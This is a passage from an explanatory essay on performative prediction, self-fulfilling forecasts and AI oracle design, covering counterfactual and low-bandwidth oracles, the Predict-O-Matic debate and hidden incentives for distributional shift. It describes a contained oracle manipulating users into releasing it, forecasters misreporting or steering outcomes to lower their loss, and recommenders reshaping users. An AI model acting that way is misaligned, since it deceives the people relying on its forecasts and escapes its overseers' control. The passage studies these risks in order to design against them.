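The algorithms derived from the inference framework do much worse. They average over the two worlds before exponentiating, so action 2 has an expected reward of 0 and looks worse than every other action. With 100 actions, a gap of 0.001 between action 1 and the fillers, and a temperature of 1, the learner tries action 2 about once in 270 attempts. At a temperature of 0.2, it tries action 2 about once in 14,600. These probabilities are calculated from the paper's set-up. Regret grows in proportion to N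 at the best setting, and typically exponentially at others.

The framework calls this distribution a posterior over optimal actions. The distribution gives action 2 a probability of 1/270, but the learner's actual probability that action 2 is best is 1/2. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the distribution is generally not closely related to the probability a learner should assign to an action being optimal. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about how the world works that more data can reduce.

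Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, uses that probability. Before each attempt, the learner draws one world from its posterior and takes the best action for that world. In the good world, it wastes one attempt on average before drawing the right world, for a regret of 1. In the bad world, it tries action 2 once, for a regret of 3. Its average regret is 2 however many actions there are.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a fix within the framework, K-learning, which exponentiates before averaging over the possible worlds. Action 2's score then reflects the chance that its reward is +2. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.2, the exact rule gives action 2 a probability of 43%. K-learning's regret on the problem is at most 2.2.

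The same operation went wrong with option B, but it helps here. B's outcome is random on every attempt, so optimism about it lowers the expected reward each time. The sign of action 2's reward is unknown but fixed, so one attempt reveals it, and if it is positive, the agent can keep collecting that reward. A sound version of the method has to treat chance and ignorance differently, and the single variable "optimal" does not distinguish them.

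A second test, DeepSea, is a square grid where the learner starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, which the learner can reach only by moving right at every step. With 20 steps, random moves get there about once in a million attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well to large grids, while soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm from the inference framework, did not. Neural network versions of the three methods showed the same pattern.

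O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the framework can do extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, and that they are often easy to implement. Entropy can also be useful in its own right. In one experiment that Levine reports, a four-legged robot got a reward for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning would produce a robot that runs in one arbitrary direction, while the maximum entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for later training.

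To answer what such a posterior is about, Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, defines it over policies instead of runs. Each policy gets a weight of exp(expected return), and an action's probability is the share of the total weight held by policies that choose it. Tolpin takes the environment as known and interprets the spread as uncertainty about preferences, with larger differences in return expressing stronger preferences.

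For options A and B this again gives 0.44, because it averages over luck first. The result can differ from the maximum entropy answer when a situation recurs. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action ends the task with a reward of 1, and the other gives no reward and has a 50% chance of leading back to the same choice. The posterior over policies gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73. The maximum entropy policy gives it only 0.55, because its objective counts the entropy of the choice again each time the choice recurs.

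Tolpin's construction also uses no invented observation. Its "posterior" combines a uniform prior over policies with a reward and contains no data.

### Recorded events and wished-for events

Toussaint points out in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* that inference in sensor processing yields a posterior over states given observations, while inference in action selection yields a posterior over actions. The mathematics is largely the same, but the sensor reading has been observed, whereas nobody has observed that the future is "optimal".

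If an old file in world B records no run but is missing its announcement, the probability that the announcement was a warning is 52%. This is an ordinary posterior, conditioned on a recorded fact. Now suppose the supervisor faces a new bank, conditions on "no run" and warns with probability 52%. The formula and the number are the same, but no one knows yet whether there will be a run, and the supervisor conditions on "no run" because they want that outcome. So matching a posterior does not rule out agency, since the posterior may be conditioned on an outcome that someone wants.

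A target that stays the same whatever happens after the answer is also not enough to make an AI non-agentic. With an even prior over worlds A and B, the expected reward is 0.90 for "safe" and 0.74 for a warning. With the dynamics fixed and a temperature of 1, the policy warns with probability 0.46. The prior, the records and the reward determine that probability before any announcement. At a temperature of 0.01, the same procedure announces "safe" almost every time because "safe" has the better expected outcome, so it is a planner even though its target is literally consequence-independent.

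The formula alone does not make a system agentic either. Levine cites work that uses Ziebart's kind of model to forecast human behavior and infer what people intend. A forecaster who gives a stranger a 0.44 chance of picking option B uses the same expression as the policy that picks B 44% of the time. But the rewards in the forecaster's formula represent the stranger's goal. The forecaster learned them from records of past choices and is penalized under log loss if the stranger picks A.

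We therefore need to ask whether the conditioning event is recorded data or a future that someone wants. The training data may not be enough to tell. A return-conditioned model learns from records with real scores, so its training is ordinary posterior matching. A developer introduces the desired future later, by writing a high score at the top of a record for a task that hasn't started yet.

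## Forecasts that change what they forecast: from election polls to oracle AI, 1948 to 2019

A predictor can come to favor an outcome even if nobody conditions it on a desired one, because people act on its forecasts.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) illustrated the mechanism with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, until a rumor spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They line up to withdraw their money, and within two days the rumor is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He noted that predictions about people can change what they do, though predictions about Halley's comet don't change its orbit. In a footnote, he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes behavior. A warning that brings a rescue,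 as in world B, is an example.

Merton also observed that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Log loss can't correct this, because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and so gives the same score to a forecaster who foresaw a bank run and one who caused it.

His main application was racial prejudice. White union members kept Black workers out on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many Black workers, shut out of other jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to justify the exclusion. In industries where unions had admitted Black workers, strikebreaking among them almost disappeared. A model trained on the earlier records would have learned how often Black workers broke strikes under exclusion, but would have wrongly predicted the effect of admitting them.

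### When a public forecast can be correct

Economists had worried about the problem even earlier. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that correct economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the formal reply, which came in two papers from 1954. Herbert Simon's was about election forecasts. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) separated private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can.

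Simon considered that a poll could move voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or away from the leader (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each published point above 50 adds 0.4 points to the result (invented figures again). If the pollster publishes the private estimate of 52%, the candidate gets 52.8%. But if the pollster publishes 53.3%, the candidate gets 53.3%. With an underdog effect of the same size, publishing 51.4% gives a result of 51.4%. The 53.3% and 51.4% forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct after their publication has affected the vote.

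A self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Let R(q) be the outcome, between 0 and 1, that follows a published forecast q. Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, R(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0 and at most 0 when q = 1. Because R is continuous, R(q) − q must equal 0 for some q, and that forecast matches the outcome it produces. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

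The proof doesn't show which number to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster would need to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct number depends on it. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the main difficulties in predicting society are those of private prediction. In Palacio-Vera's model, this holds only if a significant share of people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. If everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless a public prediction uses only a very narrow class of data, a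 statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

The proof also fails if the response jumps. Suppose a bank's risk of a run is 0.5 without help and 0.05 if regulators rescue it, and they rescue every bank whose published risk is 0.3 or more. Any forecast below 0.3 is too low, and any forecast of 0.3 or more is too high.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomizing avoids this problem. The forecaster could publish 0.299 for five banks out of nine and 0.300 for the other four. Runs would follow 50% of the 0.299 forecasts and 5% of the 0.300 forecasts, or 30% overall (5/9 × 0.5 + 4/9 × 0.05). Anyone who rounds to two decimals would see a forecast of 0.30 and a run rate of 30%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always reach this kind of calibration efficiently by learning from the outcomes of its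 own forecasts, however abruptly people respond.

Calibration of this kind can be nearly useless, as Perdomo also stresses. No bank in the example has a risk of 0.30, and the forecasts do not distinguish the banks at 0.5 from those at 0.05. Their average log loss is 0.61. Publishing 0.300 for every bank would trigger a rescue each time and lower the log loss to 0.40, even though it would overstate the risk sixfold.

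### Two correct answers

A jump in the other direction can produce two self-consistent forecasts. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 if the published forecast is below 0.3 and 0.97 otherwise, because a high forecast frightens depositors. A forecast of 0.2 is then correct, and so is a forecast of 0.97. Their expected log losses are

forecast 0.2: −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50

forecast 0.97: −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 0.03 ln 0.03) ≈ 0.13

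If a developer tries each kind of forecaster on 100 banks, about 20 banks suffer a run in the first group and about 97 in the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the lower loss, so a developer who selects on realized loss keeps the one that causes runs. This selection favors predictable outcomes, whether or not they are runs. If a low forecast cut the risk of a run to 0.01, its loss would be about 0.06, and the developer would keep the forecaster that prevents runs.

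The old bank records gave a single posterior. Here, even someone who knew exactly how the outcome responds to the forecast couldn't tell from the evidence whether to publish 0.2 or 0.97. Something else has to settle the choice, such as the starting point of training, a selection step or an explicit rule like the one LawZero includes in its design.

A forecaster that minimizes its expected loss need not even give one of the correct answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI whose published forecast p leads to a run with probability

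f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The log loss, calculated from their formula, is 0.33 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.67 for 0.6. But the lowest loss, about 0.25, comes from a forecast of about 0.97, which leads to a run with probability 0.94. Raising the forecast above 0.9 makes a run more likely and so the outcome more predictable. Up to about 0.97, the added predictability lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it.

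The guarantee behind strictly proper scores fails here because the forecast changes the distribution of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, outcomes can respond to forecasts in such a way that the only self-consistent forecast isn't the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions about which responses are likely, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, they construct scores that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Since 2020, research on performative prediction has drawn a similar distinction, calling forecasts that fit the data they induce "stable" and forecasts that score best "optimal".

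### Oracles and their answers

AI safety researchers came to the problem through oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how to control one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). In 2017, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy published guidelines for containing AI systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect containment. They point out that an oracle would still affect the world through its answers, and that a capable one might manipulate its users into releasing it.

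The model is deliberately pessimistic. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximizes reward. At least one possible answer would lead to its release, which brings the maximum reward, so it gives that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove that incentive, but also its reason to answer well.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle keeps the shutdown and adds a reward that depends on an answer nobody reads:

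1. People ask about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, which hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the true value and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

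Let F be the quantity, o the answer and S the score. The expected reward is

P(erasure) × E[S(F, o) | erasure]

When an erasure occurs, nobody has seen the answer o, so F doesn't depend on it. F then has a fixed distribution again, as proper scoring rules require, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the bank with two correct answers also has a risk of 0.2 when nobody publishes anything. An answer of 0.97 would still cause a run if people read it, but the oracle gets no reward in those cases. In the erased cases, that answer's log loss would average 2.81, compared with 0.50 for an answer of 0.2. The design therefore also picks out one answer where self-consistency allowed two. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the state of the actual world because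 that state doesn't affect its reward.

As in consequence-scored training, the oracle is scored after it answers, but its answer can't affect the outcome that determines the score. In this respect the oracle resembles the forecaster trained with REINFORCE on old bank records. This protection works only if the automated scorer can't be manipulated and the oracle pursues only this reward.

### What the counterfactual oracle costs

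The main drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people saw them, each company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from episodes in which nobody saw its predictions. Its error fell to zero on those episodes, but not on the ones in which its predictions were published.

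One company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. The oracle predicts 6, and after publication the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a perfect counterfactual oracle's published predictions would have a mean squared error of about 19 (calculated from their set-up).

For some questions, the useful forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. "The bank will fail if nobody acts" is a good warning even if it leads to a rescue.

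The design also limits what people can ask, because a machine has to score the answer. To score an answer about whether a medical treatment will work, people have to carry out the treatment in the erased cases, without having seen the oracle's answer. Each erasure also loses an answer, and users can't just ask a second oracle, because if the first oracle anticipated that, its best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing answers with a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. The answers then depend on how well that model represents what happens when nobody reads them.

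### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The developers list outputs they believe are safe, in the simplest case "yes" and "no", and the oracle has to choose from the list. To find the stock that will do best next week, they could list the companies and reward the oracle according to how its choice ranks at the end of the week, with a reward of 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

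An answer that would get the oracle released would still earn the highest reward, but the restriction keeps it off the list. The oracle also still has an incentive to influence the outcome. If the list for the bank were "0.2" and "0.97" and the reward were the log score, the oracle would choose 0.97 and cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

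Low bandwidth also limits how much information the oracle can give. If the developers trust no message longer than 5 bits, the oracle has only 32 possible answers. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each would produce a 10-bit answer, but two halves that are harmless alone could combine into a dangerous message, and both oracles would gain from the release. Splitting the answer is safe only if the developers can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, the oracle's reward must cover a single answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

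In exchange, people can ask questions that no machine could score. To find a promising research project, for example, they could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seems to them. This training scores the oracle on the consequences of its answers. The method's safety depends on the list of answers, and the developers' judgment of the result becomes part of what the oracle optimizes.

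### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Both designs defend against a system that maximizes reward. In 2019, writers on the AI Alignment Forum argued over whether an ordinary predictor would have the dangerous incentive at all. Armstrong warned there that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad, since it only has to come true. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about an all-purpose prediction machine and the worry that it would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

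The case against the worry is that an ordinary training update takes the outcome as given. For a forecast p that leads to a run with probability f(p), the expected log score is f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p). Its slope has two parts:

(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

The first part corrects the forecast toward the actual probability of a run, and the second changes that probability to make the outcome easier to predict. An ordinary log loss update follows only the first part on average, much as DAgger's retraining ignores the policy's influence on which positions come up. In the newspaper example at p = 0.9, the first part is zero and the second is about 1.4, so ordinary training would stay there while a score maximizer would move up toward 0.97. If a developer used REINFORCE to reward published forecasts for their accuracy, training would follow both parts.

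In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to Demski, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. His "dualist" predictor treats information about itself like any other data, without recognizing that it is the system in question. He offered the prize to a commenter who could explain how this might go wrong. Demski suggested an easy answer, inner misalignment, in which training produces a model whose goals differ from the training objective. Maxwell wanted objections to his specific argument and ruled out widely known safety concerns. That leaves open the possibility that a predictor trained only by ordinary updates could acquire a goal that the updates don't contain.

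Maxwell's next post was *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Even a predictor that doesn't recognize itself can learn from records that runs tend to follow published forecasts of runs, and it could then use its own forecast as evidence of a run.

Feedback can lead to the worse answer even when the system has no goals and learns nothing about forecasts. Suppose a simple forecaster starts at 0.2 in the two-answer example and moves a tenth of the way toward each outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Two runs in a row take it from 0.2 to 0.28 and then to 0.35. Above 0.3, the chance of a run is 0.97, so the forecast climbs toward that number. From there, it would take 12 banks in a row without a run to bring it back below 0.3, and each has a 0.03 probability of avoiding one. The forecaster never compares the two answers or their losses. It ends up near 0.97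 because chance will eventually push it from 0.2 to above 0.3 but is very unlikely to bring it back.

Erasure helps here too. If the forecaster updated only on banks whose forecasts nobody had seen, and those banks had a risk of 0.2, its forecast would keep returning to 0.2. But chance would still occasionally push the forecast above 0.3, and published forecasts would then cause runs until it came back down.

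## Performative prediction and hidden incentives, since 2020

In the two-answer example, the forecast drifted from 0.2 to 0.97 because the depositors' reaction jumped at one threshold. Many reactions are more gradual, and developers usually cope with shifting data by retraining on the latest outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved when this routine settles down and described what it settles on. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later gave their survey of the field the same main title.)

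### The data a model induces

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of supervised learning with a function, D(θ), which gives the distribution of examples after a developer deploys the model with parameters θ. In the notation for interventions, this is the distribution under do(θ). In one of their examples, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant may well default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

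A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it induces:

performative risk of θ = E over z ~ D(θ) of loss(θ, z)

Here z is one example, such as a bank and what happened to it. Because θ both produces the forecasts and affects the data, "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. If forecasts don't affect the data, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the two definitions pick out the same model.

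Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also fits this framework, with the policy in place of the model. The framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. That assumption would fail if depositors stopped believing a forecaster after a few false alarms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several extensions that relax it.

### Retraining until the forecast stops moving

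Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.6q when the supervisor publishes a forecast of q. The old records give a forecast of 0.10. Once the supervisor publishes it, 16% of banks suffer a run, so retraining on that year's outcomes gives 0.16. Repeating the process gives 0.196, 0.218 and 0.231, and the forecast approaches 0.25. At 0.25, retraining no longer changes the forecast, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. For a single number like this, the performatively stable forecast is the self-consistent one.

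The distance from 0.25 starts at 0.15 and shrinks by a factor of 0.6 in each round. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues predicts this factor from three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they induce differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure of difference between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other. For yes-or-no outcomes it is just the difference between the two probabilities, so ε is 0.6 for the bank.
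- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, both when the example changes and when the parameters do.
- The strong convexity γ sets a minimum curvature. The loss must be shaped like a bowl that gets steeper at a rate of at least γ as one moves away from the bottom.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. With the squared error (y − q)² as the loss, where y is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, β and γ are both 2, and the factor is 0.6. Log loss isn't smooth near 0 and 1, but the observed frequency also minimizes it on any fixed batch of outcomes, so retraining produces the same sequence of predictions.

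The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Let G(θ) and G(θ′) be what retraining makes of them. Now take the average loss on the data from D(θ), which is lowest at G(θ), and look at its slope at the point G(θ′). By strong convexity, the slope there is at least γ times the distance between G(θ′) and G(θ). On the data from D(θ′), however, the slope at that point is zero, because G(θ′) is the bottom of that bowl. The whole slope must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of data, which smoothness and sensitivity limit. This gives

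γ |G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ slope ≤ βε |θ − θ′|

Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any of the three conditions does. If regulators rescue every bank with a published risk of 0.3 or more, as in the earlier example with the jump, retraining alternates between 0.5 and 0.05 forever. Retraining can also fail to converge when the response is smooth but steep. If each extra point of published risk lowers the actual risk by more than a point, every correction overshoots by more than the last. And if the loss is a straight line, retraining can flip between the two ends of the allowed range however weakly people respond, because a tiny change in the data can reverse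 the line's slope and move its lowest point to the other end.

"Performative Prediction" tested its theory in a simulation built on real credit-scoring data for about 18,000 people. A formula determined how applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Repeated retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little and diverged when they could change a lot.

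### The forecast with the lowest loss

The stable forecast of 0.25 is accurate, but it doesn't have the lowest loss. Averaged over the banks that respond to it, a forecast q has a log loss of

−(0.1 + 0.6q) ln q − (0.9 − 0.6q) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at a forecast of about 0.05 (0.047, to be more exact).

| Published forecast | Share of banks with a run | Average log loss | How a developer arrives at it |
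|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.46 | Training on the old records |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | Retraining on outcomes until the forecast stops moving |
| 0.047 | 0.13 | 0.43 | Choosing the lowest realized loss |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to reach a low performative risk. If the developer has deployed φ and is considering θ, then

performative risk of θ = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

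where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ induced. They call a reduction in this term learning, meaning a better fit to current conditions. The bracket measures steering, the gain from moving the data somewhere easier to predict.

Suppose the supervisor is publishing a forecast of 0.25 and considers switching to 0.047. Under current conditions, where a quarter of the banks suffer a run, the low forecast has a loss of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the current one. Publishing the low forecast reduces the run rate to 0.13, which lowers its loss by 0.37, to 0.43, so all of the improvement comes from steering. The low forecast is also a misreport, because it understates the new 13% risk. A forecast of 0.13 would have a loss of 0.38 at that run rate, but the forecaster has to accept the extra 0.05 because the understatement keeps depositors calm.

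The retrained forecaster does neither of these things. Its forecasts affect depositors and raise the run rate from 0.10 to 0.25, but each update only moves the forecast toward the latest run rate. Like the simple forecaster in the two-answer example, it never compares losses. Its realized loss rises as its accuracy improves, from 0.46 to 0.50 to 0.53 over the first three publications. A developer who saved every version and kept the one with the lowest realized loss would go back to the forecast of 0.10, which understated the risk by six percentage points.

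Steering leads to fewer runs here, but as in the two-answer example, it favors whichever outcome is easier to predict. If the chance of a run were 0.3 + 0.6q, the stable forecast would be 0.75, but a forecast of about 0.95 would have the lowest loss, and 87% of banks would then have runs.

A bowl-shaped loss doesn't prevent any of this. In the original example, the performative risk under squared error is 0.1 + 0.4q − 0.2q², which bends downward, and the best-scoring forecast is zero. Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can bend downward even where retraining is certain to converge. They also show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the outcome. For the bank, this bound is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rules out very little. If each published point added 0.01 points to the risk instead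 of 0.6, the bound would be 0.01, and steering could gain very little.

A developer can check whether a deployed model is stable by seeing whether another model would have fit the resulting data better. Those data don't show what data another model would have induced, so to find the optimum without knowing how people respond, the developer has to release variants and compare what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that nudge the parameters and measure the effect, and others that borrow from multi-armed bandits. These methods matter for the question of agency because they all score a model by the consequences of deploying it, even if the score is accuracy.

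A developer can also predict what would happen if no model were deployed, instead of trying to match the outcome that follows deployment. The framework has no term for this case, so Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, add one and define a baseline predictor that estimates outcomes under do(no deployment). For the bank, its prediction would be 0.10, the same as a counterfactual oracle's. This predictor doesn't minimize performative risk, but under their assumptions a developer can re-estimate it from data collected after deployment and get the same predictor.

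### Selection outside the training loop

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the distributions those models induce. By that standard, 0.047 is a better forecast than 0.25. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, disagree about many such cases. They think a news recommender that makes its users easier to predict has changed the task instead of solving it, and they ask what keeps a learner from doing this when doing so would improve its performance.

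Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive is present and whether it is revealed. An incentive to change the data is present if doing so would improve the score. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. Ordinary training on prediction errors hides the incentive because each update treats the outcome as given. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer could reveal the incentive without changing the loss.

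In the first unit test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it also stops the other from being random at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. A learner passes if it ignores this later benefit.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The developers trained the agent with REINFORCE on the immediate reward alone. An agent trained this way should defect, so defecting counts as a pass.

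Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed. The loss and rewards had not changed, and each learner's own updates still ignored the future. But the copying step compared learners by their scores at the end of an interval, after their earlier moves had taken effect.

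A longer view doesn't fully explain the failures, because they occurred even with intervals of a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and so tends to be in a good position when learners are compared. They found support for this in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. With no outer loop, and considering only immediate rewards, it still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This required a special starting condition, without which the agent always learned to defect. Still, it means that data that depends on a learner's own policy can mislead a short-sighted learner into behavior that looks far-sighted, even when nobody selects for it.

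Their third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will click and puts an article in the top spot. Users who like the top article become more loyal to the site, and showing users an article increases their interest in that type. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. In the trials with it, they used only the copying step and selected on accuracy, much like a developer who releases ten forecasters in ten cities and keeps the best.

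Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. In these simulations the audience typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built some drift into the environment, so the finding is only that selection increased it. The increase appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, the selected recommenders caused less drift than the others, which suggests that a model has to be fairly good before selection can find the strategies that change its users.

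The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and rotates the learners through them at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage when the learners are compared. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its level under ordinary training, though with ten learners and one-step intervals cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the drift, and without population-based training it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the audience diverge, so a learner that moves between them faces a different task each time.

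In the bank example, the effect of selecting between models depends on how many cases each model handles. Suppose a developer releases one model that publishes 0.24 and another that publishes 0.25, each to its own set of banks. The lower forecast's expected loss is 0.0066 lower. With 1,000 banks per model, chance typically shifts the difference in average loss by about 0.021, so the comparison is mostly noise. With a million cases per model, chance shifts it by only 0.0007, and the lower forecast has the lower average loss nearly every time. Repeatedly selecting the model with the lower loss would then move the published number down toward 0.047, even if every model's own training pulled it toward 0.25. A website can record a million clicks in a day, though no national supervisor has a million banks to observe.

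### How strongly people respond

This matters only if deployed predictions change behavior, and researchers have measured that effect directly for search engines. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly altered search results pages before users saw them. The extension could leave the page unchanged, swap the first two results, swap the first and third, or hide the advertisements. They collected about 57,000 clicks from 85 volunteers between September 2023 and January 2024, nearly all of them on Google.

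The top result got 43% of the clicks in its usual place and 24% when it appeared one place lower for the same kind of search. Two places lower, it lost more than half of its clicks. On searches with a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when a one-place demotion was combined with advertisements and boxes. The volunteers may not be typical, because the researchers had contacted them personally or by email, but the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place demotion in its case against Google over shopping results.

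Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures to put a lower bound on Google's performative power, the average amount by which a platform could change people's outcomes by changing its algorithm. The measure comes from *Performative Power* (2022), which derived a much smaller bound from older data on search advertising. In that data, moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%.

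Under every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Click logs used to train a system would therefore support almost any of these orderings, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the rankings close to performatively stable. But the orderings were not equally good, because Google's original first choice got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. This difference showed up only because the order was randomized.

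### Accurate models that harm patients

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, proposes rating predictive models by how strongly they affect their environment and how severe the effects are. When a search result is demoted, someone usually loses a visit. Predictions in medicine can have more serious effects. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe how a hospital could cause harm without noticing.

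In their hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only the patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors do worse, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

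To see what the monitoring would show, suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumors, and that 50% of them survive six months with treatment and 30% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumors, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. These numbers are also invented.

| | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
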